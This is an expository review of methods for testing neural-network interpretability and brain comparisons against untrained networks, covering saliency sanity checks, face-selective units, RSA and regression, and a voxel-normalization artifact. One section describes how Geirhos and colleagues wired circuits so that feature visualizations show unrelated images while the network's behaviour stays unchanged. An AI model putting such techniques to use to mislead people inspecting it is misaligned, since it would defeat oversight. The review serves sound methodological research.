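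The original test is still commonly used. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity to the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized a vision transformer from the top down and reported low similarity between the maps, although Pearson correlation gave higher values than rank correlation. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tried top-down, bottom-up and single-layer randomization, and found that the maps lost their structure as soon as the first layer was random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) used the efficient variant on satellite and aerial images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that the choice of random weights also matters, so experimenters should state how they drew them. A pass now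 means that a map depends on the weights in some way, but doesn't establish that the map explains the network's decision.

### Visualizations that do not match behaviour

Another weakness of feature visualizations is that the optimizer can create images unlike any the network normally receives. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks whose visualizations are unrelated to their behaviour on photographs.

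Suppose a unit F responds to feathers and a unit D to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic visualizations. They then wired up a new unit A, which in effect computes

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number. On a photograph, E is 1, the first term vanishes, and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0 and A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. With such a circuit on every output unit of Inception-V1, the researchers could rearrange all the visualizations or replace them with the Mona Lisa. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

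The second method of Geirhos and colleagues needs no classifier. Visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added units with thresholds that photographs never reach. These extra units are inactive in normal use but determine the visualization once the optimizer raises the activation high enough. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 visualizations became nearly identical, while accuracy on the validation photographs did not change.

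These results require tampering with a network, but ordinary networks show a milder version of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that a good visualization of a cat unit should activate much the same intermediate units as photographs of cats. They compared activations layer by layer, using the similarity between photographs of the same class as an upper limit. The networks processed visualizations largely along different paths from photographs. They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

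That conclusion may be a little too strong. A visualization of a cat unit might contain several faces and no sofa, so we should expect it to differ somewhat from cat photographs, and it may still show a pattern the unit responds to. But nobody can assume that the pattern plays the same role in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that visualizations can be guaranteed reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network. Chris Olah and colleagues, who published the standard version of the method in 2017, had warned that it would never be enough on its own.

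*Feature Accentuation* tries to keep the optimizer on a natural path by starting from a photograph x₀ and maximizing

f(x) − λ‖b(x) − b(x₀)‖

where b gives the activations of a chosen layer, usually an early one. The method applies the same random crops and noise to both images at each step. With a suitable λ, the resulting pictures followed a class's typical path even more closely, on average, than real photographs of that class did. With λ = 0, they moved towards the unnatural paths of ordinary visualizations.

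This is an improvement, but it follows partly from the method's design, because the second term penalizes departures from the photograph's own activations. The pictures can also be misleading. When the method accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, bus-like features appeared, although the network associated nothing in the iguana with a bus. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a mask that hides changes in regions that did not contribute to the feature.

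### What would count as evidence of learning

Suppose a visualization shows a dog's face and a researcher claims that the unit has learned to detect dogs. The first control is to repeat the procedure on the same architecture with several sets of random weights, keeping the prior, optimizer and number of steps the same. If random units also produce dog faces, the faces probably come from the prior, as could easily happen with a generator trained on photographs of dogs. If random units produce only stripes or blobs, the trained weights have contributed something.

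Another test is to keep the trained weights fixed and change the prior. If the dog's face comes from the weights, it should remain when a weaker prior, such as a smoothness penalty, replaces the learned generator, even if it becomes harder to see. A network trained on shuffled labels is another control. If its units give similar pictures, training on images may have produced the feature, but learning the category "dog" did not.

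The claim also needs evidence from photographs, because the circuits that Geirhos and colleagues built could pass all of these checks. The picture should predict which new photographs activate the unit. Dogs in unfamiliar settings should activate it, and other furry animals should activate it less. Covering the dog's face should lower the response more than covering an equally large and detailed part of the background.

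## Face-selective units and visual-cortex comparisons in untrained networks

In monkeys and people, some neurons in the higher visual areas respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, and neuroscientists disagree about whether these neurons need visual experience to develop. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found units with a similar preference in AlexNet with random weights. They suggested that random wiring might be enough to give young animals a primitive ability to detect faces. Calling these units face detectors requires the same evidence as calling a unit in a trained network a dog detector. The units should prefer faces in new images, and nothing simpler than a face should explain the preference.

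### Picking the face units

Baek and colleagues kept AlexNet's five convolutional layers, discarded the fully connected layers and drew the remaining weights from a zero-centred Gaussian. The fifth layer has 256 channels on a 13×13 grid, and the researchers treated each channel at each position as a separate unit, for a total of 43,264.

They showed the network 200 greyscale images from each of six classes: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. The classes had similar luminance, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other classes. They made each comparison with a rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of responses tends to rank above the other. The threshold was P < 0.001, with no correction for the number of units.

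On average, 250 units per network passed, or about 0.6% of the layer, with a standard deviation of 63 across 100 networks. Such units were very rare in the first two layers and made up about 0.5% of the third. Baek and colleagues measured the strength of each unit's preference as

(mean response to faces − mean response to non-faces) / √((σ²_face + σ²_nonface)/2)

where σ² is the variance of the responses. The average was similar to that of 158 face-selective neurons recorded in monkeys. Both averages include only units or neurons that already preferred faces, so some similarity is to be expected.

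They also used two methods to reconstruct each unit's preferred image. The first showed the network 2,500 blurred bright or dark spots, summed them weighted by the unit's responses, and refined the result over 100 rounds. The second searched the outputs of a generator trained on ImageNet. Both produced face-like pictures for the face units. The generator may have contributed some of the detail in its pictures. The blurred spots contain no faces, so the first method shows that the units respond to a roughly face-like layout.

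The layout could come from how the units were selected rather than from the architecture, though. Picking 250 of 43,264 units because they respond to faces adds about seven bits of information about faces per unit picked, even though no weights change. With so many random units, some will resemble a blurred face by chance.

### Chance and low-level features

Chance explains few of the 250 face-selective units. If the classes did not differ, about 22 of the 43,264 units would pass a single comparison in favour of faces, and fewer would pass all five. Most of the 250 therefore respond more to these face images, but they may be responding to a very simple feature.

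The preference can also be weak. With 200 images per class, a unit passes if a randomly chosen face gives a higher response than a randomly chosen chair about 60% of the time, and likewise for the other classes. Almost any systematic difference between the classes can produce a preference this weak. If faces are, on average, brighter in the middle than the other images, a random linear filter over that area is as likely to respond positively to the difference as negatively, so about half of such filters would favour faces. Matching overall luminance and contrast does not prevent this, because the classes can still differ in where the light and dark areas are.

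The results for other objects fit this explanation. Among the units that Baek and colleagues analysed in detail, 465 preferred faces, 772 horns, 107 flowers, 63 chairs and seven hands. Only 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes they tested had any selective units. Classes whose images formed tighter clusters in the network's responses tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59). Baek and colleagues conclude that faces may not be a special case, and that objects with a simple, regular layout are more likely to produce selective units.

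The controls rule out some simple explanations, but the face units might still prefer any bright oval with dark patches in the right places. The units responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, but this result was guaranteed because scrambled faces were among the classes used to pick the units. A better control used "texforms", which keep the local texture of a face but destroy its layout. The units responded less to these too, so they do not simply prefer skin-like texture. They also responded strongly to four sets of faces not used in the selection, but these faces share the same coarse layout.

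Another control varied the width of the weight distribution from 5% to 200% of its usual value, and the number of face units hardly changed. This is little evidence of robustness, because in a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies all of a layer's responses by a common factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.

### Detecting faces, and the effect of training

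To test whether the face units could detect faces, Baek and colleagues trained a support vector machine on responses to 40 face and 40 non-face images, then tested it on other images. Using the 465 face units, it did almost as well as with the whole layer, and much better than with the same number of non-selective units. The filters were random, but the classifier had learned from labelled faces. Units selective for other classes also supported face detection about as well as the face units. The layer as a whole therefore separates these classes, and the face units have no special role in detecting faces.

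The units' average preference for faces became stronger after training on ImageNet with an added class of faces, although the added faces came from the study's own face images. The preference became weaker after training on either 500 ImageNet classes without recognizable faces or ordinary ImageNet, in which faces appear but are not a labelled class.

### Rotated objects and numbers of dots

*Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Cheon, Baek and Paik, 2022), from the same group, repeated the experiment with computer models of nine kinds of object. Each network had an average of 565 units selective for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors. The other six classes, which included beds, chairs and tables, averaged only 32.

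When Cheon and colleagues rotated the objects, one toilet-selective unit stayed selective over a range of 105°. On average, the units' selectivity persisted over a wider range of rotation than the correlation between the raw images did, though pooling alone might account for some of this. Cheon and colleagues traced this tolerance to the random weights between the last two layers. Some fourth-layer units respond most strongly to a toilet seen from the left, and others to one seen from the front or the right. A fifth-layer unit responds to every view if its random weights from all of these units happen to be similar.

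Each network had about 96 such viewpoint-invariant toilet units, compared with about 504 that preferred one view. A unit counted as invariant if its responses to five viewpoints did not differ significantly. With 50 images per viewpoint, the test could have missed small differences.

In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported units in a randomly initialized AlexNet that respond most to a particular number of dots. They explained these as combinations of units whose responses rise with the number of dots and units whose responses fall. For example, suppose that for 2, 8 and 32 dots one unit gives responses of 1, 4 and 5, and another gives 6, 5 and 1. The sums are 7, 9 and 6, so a unit that weights both inputs equally responds most to eight dots.

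Kim and colleagues argue that such units can represent number independently of low-level cues. Excluding every cue is difficult because changing the number of dots always changes something else. For instance, if the total area stays the same, 16 dots have four times the total edge length of one dot, so a unit that measures edge length also tracks the number of dots.

### A stricter test of selectivity

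In their 2026 preprint *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty dispute the claim that untrained networks have category-selective units. To select units, they used a standard set of images for locating face, body and scene areas in the human brain, with 288 images in most categories. A unit had to prefer its category to every other one with a t-value (the difference between two mean responses divided by its standard error) above 7. They then checked the selected units on a separate set of 80 images each of faces, bodies, scenes and objects.

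Selective units appeared reliably in trained networks. None of 20 untrained networks (four architectures, each with five sets of random weights) met the criterion across faces, bodies and scenes, and several had no selective units. Lowering the threshold to 3 produced some selective units, but their preferences did not consistently hold for the separate images.

The two studies partly disagree because they set different thresholds. With 288 images per category, a t-value of 7 requires a difference of about 0.58 standard deviations between the mean responses, and a t-value of 3 requires 0.25. Baek and colleagues' criterion corresponds to about 0.34, so it would have excluded the weakest units that Dipani and Ratan Murty found at the lower threshold. The new study also drew its random weights by a different rule, so it isn't an exact replication. Its results suggest that random networks contain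 weak preferences, which may depend heavily on the test images.

Units can strongly prefer faces without responding like the brain's face areas. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared responses to 515 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains brain scans of eight people. After correction for measurement noise, average responses in the fusiform face area correlated at about 0.98 between people. The correlation between this area and face units in the best trained network was 0.32 lower. Trained face units also exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces.

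### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

Comparing whole layers avoids the problem of choosing individual units. Experimenters show the same images to a network and to an animal or person and record the brain's response. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons.

With regression, researchers predict each voxel's response from a weighted sum of the network's features, usually with a penalty on large weights. They fit the weights on some images and correlate the predictions with the measured responses on others. The network stays fixed, but the regression can give useful features large weights and the rest little or none, so a random network can score well even if only some of its features resemble anything in the brain.

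Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how differently a network responds to the two images in every possible pair, and does the same for a brain area. It then correlates the two sets of distances. Suppose the network's distances between images A and B, A and C, and B and C are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, and the brain area's are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. Both put the three pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. RSA uses every feature without fitting weights, so a network can score well on RSA and badly on a method that does fit them, or the reverse.

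### Wide random networks

In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) make the best case for the architecture. They built dozens of untrained convolutional networks, fully connected networks and transformers, and tested how well the networks predicted recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and humans. Convolutional networks did well if they combined pooling with a large increase in the number of channels from layer to layer. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that these networks came close to classic pretrained models.

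Adding channels helped convolutional networks much more than similar increases in size helped fully connected networks and transformers, so the convolutional architecture must contribute to the improvement. Some of the improvement could also come from giving the regression more features to choose from, which could raise the score of any wide network. Pooled convolutional features describe what is in each part of an image without depending on its exact position, which may be why adding more of them helps.

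Searching for a suitable architecture can raise an untrained network's scores. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025) used an evolutionary search to find convolutional networks that match brain data. With random weights, these networks scored higher than pretrained classifiers under both regression and RSA. However, the search used brain data to choose the architectures, so the results don't indicate how well a standard design would score with random weights.

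### Early and late visual areas

Other studies found that random networks match later visual areas less well. Truzzi and Cusack (2025), in *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted*, found that sufficiently complex random networks can match the early areas but not the later ones. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting*, compared nine architectures with the human inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late area that responds to objects. Training the networks and fitting their features to brain data both improved the match.

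Training can improve a network's match to visual cortex as early as the second visual area, V2. Neurons there respond more to natural textures than to noise with the same frequencies, while neurons in V1 barely distinguish the two. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2020), in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2*, compared monkey recordings with AlexNet. The trained network developed this sensitivity in its second layer, and replacing the learned weights with random ones made it match V2 less well.

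In *Brain hierarchy score*, Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) asked whether successive network layers correspond to successive visual areas. Using fMRI from three people who viewed 1,250 photographs, they predicted each network unit's activity from each of five brain regions, V1 up to the object areas, and recorded which region predicted it best. They then correlated the order of the layers with the order of these best-predicting regions. They repeated the analysis in reverse, predicting voxels from units, and averaged the two correlations.

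Trained AlexNet scored 0.42, compared with 0.59 for predicting one person's brain from another's. Most of the 29 architectures tested scored lower with random weights than with trained ones. Later brain areas predicted the units in the upper layers of untrained AlexNet less well, so those layers no longer corresponded clearly to later areas.

These results show that the match between standard architectures and later visual areas depends heavily on training. They do not contradict the results for wide networks, because a random network can contain features that predict a late area without having its layers in the same order as the brain's areas. A low hierarchy score is also not a sign of poor vision, since the trained networks that classified ImageNet best tended to have the lowest scores.

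### The advantage that depended on normalization

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, an April 2026 preprint, compared a small network with three convolutional layers to brain scans of three people viewing 720 photographs from the THINGS collection. The untrained network matched V1 better than the version trained by backpropagation, scoring 0.053 versus 0.022 under representational similarity analysis (RSA).

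The comparison already had two weaknesses. First, the network was trained on images 32 pixels wide but tested on images 224 pixels wide, and at 32 pixels the two versions scored the same. Second, a table based only on each photograph's average luminance scored 0.054, so matching V1 this well did not require any filters.

In November 2026, Leutenegger traced the untrained network's advantage in his April preprint to how he had normalized the voxels. Voxels differ in their baseline response for reasons unrelated to the images, so researchers usually subtract each voxel's mean and divide by its standard deviation. He had calculated both statistics over all of a person's scanning sessions, but the 720 test photographs all came from one session. Any pattern specific to that session therefore remained in the response to every photograph.

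A simplified example shows how such a pattern affects RSA. Suppose that each photograph produces the shared pattern at some strength a, plus a pattern of its own with strength 1, and that the photographs' own patterns are unrelated. The correlation between the responses to two photographs is then

a₁a₂ / √((a₁² + 1)(a₂² + 1))

If both strengths are 3, the correlation is 0.9 and the distance is 0.1. If both are 1, the correlation is 0.5 and the distance is 0.5. The table then mostly records how strongly each photograph activated the area, which in V1 depends on contrast. The untrained network's table also depended more on overall strength than the trained network's. This made it more similar to the brain's table, although both networks predicted the strength for individual photographs about equally well.

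If this explanation is right, leaving the shared pattern in another dataset should create the same advantage. Leutenegger predicted this for NSD before downloading its raw responses, and the result agreed. The table shows the untrained network's RSA score in V1 minus the trained network's:

| Voxel responses | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| Not normalized | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Normalized over all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
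| Normalized within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

The NSD photographs were spread over 30 sessions, so normalizing over all of them left no pattern from a single session. Removing differences in overall strength from both tables lowered the advantage in the unnormalized NSD data from +0.116 to −0.009.

Regression avoids the problem because it fits a constant for each voxel, which absorbs any fixed offset. The trained network came out ahead in both datasets, including in all eight people in NSD. Leutenegger also tested a baseline with no network at all, which recorded only the luminance and contrast in each part of the photograph. These are the typical correlations between predicted and measured responses in V1, with each photograph divided into a 4×4 grid:

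| Features | Numbers per image | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance and contrast | 32 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Trained network | 512 | 0.086 | 0.395 |
| Untrained network | 512 | 0.043 | 0.342 |

The baseline did better than every network he tested with this method, though he gives no confidence intervals for its lead. In an object-selective region in NSD, both networks beat the baseline, and the trained network again beat the untrained one.

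Both of Leutenegger's papers are single-author preprints, and some of the results remain unexplained. In THINGS, the untrained network kept a small lead of 0.023 under a distance measure that shared patterns do not affect, but this lead did not appear in NSD. Of the 88 predictions he wrote down in advance, 24 failed. The main network was small and had learned from only 8,000 images, although trained versions of six larger ImageNet networks also beat their untrained versions under RSA in NSD.

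The dispute does not overturn the results for wide random networks, because those networks have many more channels than Leutenegger's and regression is not sensitive to the normalization problem. But if his baseline of luminance and contrast can predict V1 better than a trained network, a wide random network's V1 score may mostly reflect the same two properties. Running this baseline alongside the wide networks would show how much they add to it, especially in later areas.

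## What a comparison with an untrained network can establish

Many claims about face units, saliency maps and visual cortex rest on the same argument:

1. A trained network shows some structure S.
2. An untrained network with the same architecture also shows S.
3. Therefore the trained network did not learn S.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Both networks may show S only because the measure is too coarse to tell two different structures apart. The trained network may also produce S through a different mechanism than the untrained one, or S may come from the images or the readout in both cases.

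### Training can produce something it was not needed for

Suppose unit 12 of a random network responds most strongly to vertical stripes. During training, its weights change until it responds most strongly to a uniform surface, while unit 40, which had responded about equally to all patterns, comes to respond most strongly to vertical stripes. The network has a unit for vertical stripes both before and after training, so training is not needed for such a unit to exist, but it did produce the one in the trained network.

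If untrained networks show a property as strongly as trained ones under the same test, the property does not require training. Showing that training did not produce it in a particular network requires checking that network's own starting weights. The property must already be present there, in the same units, and must persist in copies saved during training. Training a network from starting weights that lack the property also helps. If the property then appears, training can produce it, even though some random networks already have it.

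Even if unit 12 kept its preference, training could have changed the layers above it so that the network's output depends on that unit. Comparing preferences would not detect this change, but switching the unit off in the trained network and measuring the loss of accuracy could.

Two networks can have the same accuracy but classify different images correctly. If each gets 60 of 100 images right, they may overlap on only 20, so the high scores of random filters on the early benchmarks don't show that they helped with the same images as trained filters.

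### Dimensions that random networks share

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for structure that recurs across networks. They compared 20 ResNet-18s trained on Tiny ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, with 20 that had random weights. They kept only each channel's largest response in each image, then used principal component analysis to turn each layer's channels into uncorrelated dimensions, each with one value per image.

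To measure how widely networks share a dimension, they predicted its values for 872 photographs from the activations of every other network in the same group. The median correlation between predicted and actual values is the dimension's universality. Its brain similarity is the average correlation when fMRI responses from eight people replace the other network. (They normalized the scans within each session, which avoids the problem behind the V1 dispute.)

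Most dimensions of the trained networks were specific to one network, but a few recurred in all of them. The random networks also had some dimensions that recurred in all of them, so networks can share dimensions without training.

The rank correlation between universality and brain similarity was higher for random networks (0.84) than for trained ones (0.61). But a rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, not their size. If three dimensions have universalities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and brain similarities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the rank correlation is 1. If the brain similarities are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.60, it is only 0.5, although the most universal dimension now matches the brain far better. Similarly, in the real data, brain similarity rose steeply for the most universal dimensions of trained networks, while for random networks it rose slowly and stayed much lower.

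The shared dimensions also differed in content. In the random networks' second-to-last layer, they mostly reflected simple properties such as coarse gradients of brightness. Distances between images along the 100 most universal dimensions had a correlation of only 0.05 with distances based on the meaning of the images' captions, compared with 0.37 for trained networks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the trained networks were ResNet-50s trained on various tasks and the random ones were ResNet-18s.

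Chen and Bonner attribute the random networks' shared dimensions to image statistics alone. Their experiment can't establish this, because the 20 random networks shared an architecture as well as the input photographs.

### Shared, but not with trained networks

Mahner and colleagues varied the architecture. Using 22,248 photographs of objects, they reduced each network's second-to-last layer to 50 dimensions with non-negative values. They then paired the dimensions of two networks one to one and measured the similarity of each pair, corrected for chance.

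Matching dimensions one to one is a stricter test than predicting a dimension from all the dimensions of another network. Suppose one network has a single dimension for dogs and cats together, and another has a separate dimension for each. Adding the two separate dimensions predicts the combined one perfectly. One-to-one matching pairs the combined dimension with only one of them, and with equal numbers of dogs and cats, the similarity before correction is 0.5.

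The main comparison covered 162 trained networks. As controls, Mahner and colleagues used random versions of all 79 distinct architectures, the main components of the raw pixels, and Gaussian noise in place of a network's activations:

| Dimensions from | Scored against | Mean universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | other trained networks | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | trained networks | 0.047 |
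| Raw pixels | trained networks | 0.031 |
| Gaussian noise | trained networks | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | other untrained networks | 0.223 |

Untrained networks share dimensions with similar networks at least as strongly as trained networks do, but they barely show the dimensions that trained networks share. The first two premises of the argument are true only if S has the vaguer meaning, "having dimensions in common with similar networks", so they don't support the conclusion that the trained networks' shared dimensions were there without learning.

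The pixel control's score measures agreement with trained networks, so it does not show where the untrained networks' shared dimensions come from. Scoring the pixels against the untrained networks would be more informative. A high score would suggest that the images alone are enough to produce the shared dimensions, and a low score would suggest that the random layers add something. The 79 architectures also include transformers and other designs without convolution, so the average of 0.223 does not isolate what convolutional networks have in common.

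Trained networks can also score low against other trained networks, so a low score does not reliably show that a network is untrained. Groups of ResNet-50s that had each learned a narrow task, such as removing noise or estimating depth, averaged between 0.05 and 0.12. In a separate analysis, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, close to the untrained average. Universality depends on the networks in the comparison. Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all share that feature, although it would have little in common with other networks or the brain.

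Mahner and colleagues also tested whether the shared dimensions relate to biological vision. Trained networks predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques with an average correlation of 0.355, compared with 0.162 for untrained ones. Trained networks with more universal dimensions predicted it better (a correlation of 0.74 across networks), but untrained networks showed no such relationship (0.06).

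The results for human judgments were less clear. When people picked the odd one out of three images, trained networks predicted their choice 43.8% of the time and untrained networks 35.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Yet the untrained networks with the most universal dimensions again did better, with a correlation of 0.67. Architecture and image statistics may therefore contribute something relevant to human judgments, but only a little, since untrained networks on average had less than a fifth of the trained networks' advantage over guessing.

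### When the readout or the score supplies the structure

Trained readouts can make random features look meaningful, as when Baek and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled faces to interpret their random face units. The same problem arises in transformers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite a network's activations as a few active features at a time. When a language model described these features and used the descriptions to predict where they would be active, features from random transformers often scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in larger models. Measuring the range of word fragments that each feature responded to did separate them. Features from random transformers mostly responded to one or a few fragments,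 while those from trained transformers responded to a wider range in later layers.

The autoencoder is also a trained readout, so it needs its own control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that either the language model or the autoencoder has learned the features being scored.

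### What each control isolates

A random network changes only one of the possible sources of S. Other controls remove the images, the shared filters or the network itself:

| Control | What it removes | What follows if S remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | everything the weights learned | training is not needed for S |
| The trained network's own starting weights | the effect of training on that network | S was present from the start, though training may have rebuilt it |
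| Trained weights in shuffled order | the arrangement of the weights, but not their sizes | the distribution of weights in each layer is enough |
| Raw pixels | the network | the images and the readout are enough |
| A different random filter at each position | weight sharing | S does not depend on sharing filters |
| Noise as the input | the content of the images | S does not depend on that content |
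| Noise in place of the activations | the network and the images | the readout or the measure produces S |
| Several random seeds | reliance on one draw of the weights | S is typical of the architecture and the rule for drawing weights |

These controls are most useful in combination. Suppose S appears when random networks process photographs, but disappears with raw pixels, noise images, or a different filter at each position. Then S depends on both photographs and shared filters, and no fixed percentage of it can be attributed to either. If S instead remains with raw pixels, the network may contribute nothing to it.

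Shuffling trained weights is useful when S is missing from a freshly initialized network. Training changes both the typical size of the weights and their arrangement, and the size alone may account for the difference. If S appears in the shuffled network, the arrangement was not essential. But the result depends on how the experimenter shuffles. Shuffling the weights within a single greyscale filter keeps their sum the same, so if the trained filter doesn't respond to uniform surfaces, the shuffled one doesn't either. Shuffling across the whole layer usually destroys this property. The narrower shuffle therefore preserves some of what the network learned, as do saliency tests that randomize only some layers.

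Chen and Bonner gave their random ResNet-18s the same random seeds as their trained ones. If they also used the same initialization rule and code for both groups, each random network is the starting point of a trained one. They compared the groups as a whole, but comparing each trained network with its own starting point could show which shared dimensions were already there before training and which developed during it.

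### Choosing the untrained network

An architecture has many untrained versions, and some show S more strongly than others. Heap and colleagues tested the transformers' original starting weights and Gaussian weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. On several measures, the matched weights gave results closer to those of the trained transformers than the original starting weights did. The matched weights control better for weight size, but they aren't completely untrained, because training determined their mean and variance.

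The size of a random network's weights can matter even if it doesn't change the order of each layer's responses. A readout that combines several layers may make little use of a layer whose responses are very small. Ridge regression, for example, penalizes large coefficients, so it relies less on features with small values unless the experimenter rescales them first. The early failure to generate textures with random filters probably had a similar cause. A structure may therefore seem to require training when changing the random network's scale would have been enough.

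The experimenter must also choose how to set the batch-normalization averages. If an untrained network's averages come from photographs, the comparison tests whether S needs learned weights, but not whether it needs exposure to photographs. If a trained network's weights are shuffled, the averages stored during training no longer fit the activations. The experimenter should recalculate them, because otherwise this mismatch alone may make S disappear.

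The number of random seeds limits how general a conclusion can be. One random network with S shows that S does not always require training. If S appears in all of 20 random networks, we can be 95% confident that at least 86% of networks drawn in the same way would have it. If it appears in none of 20, the true share could still be as high as 14%, or 45% if only five networks were tested. Dipani and Ratan Murty tested 20 untrained networks for category-selective units, but only five of each architecture, so their negative result is less conclusive for any one architecture.
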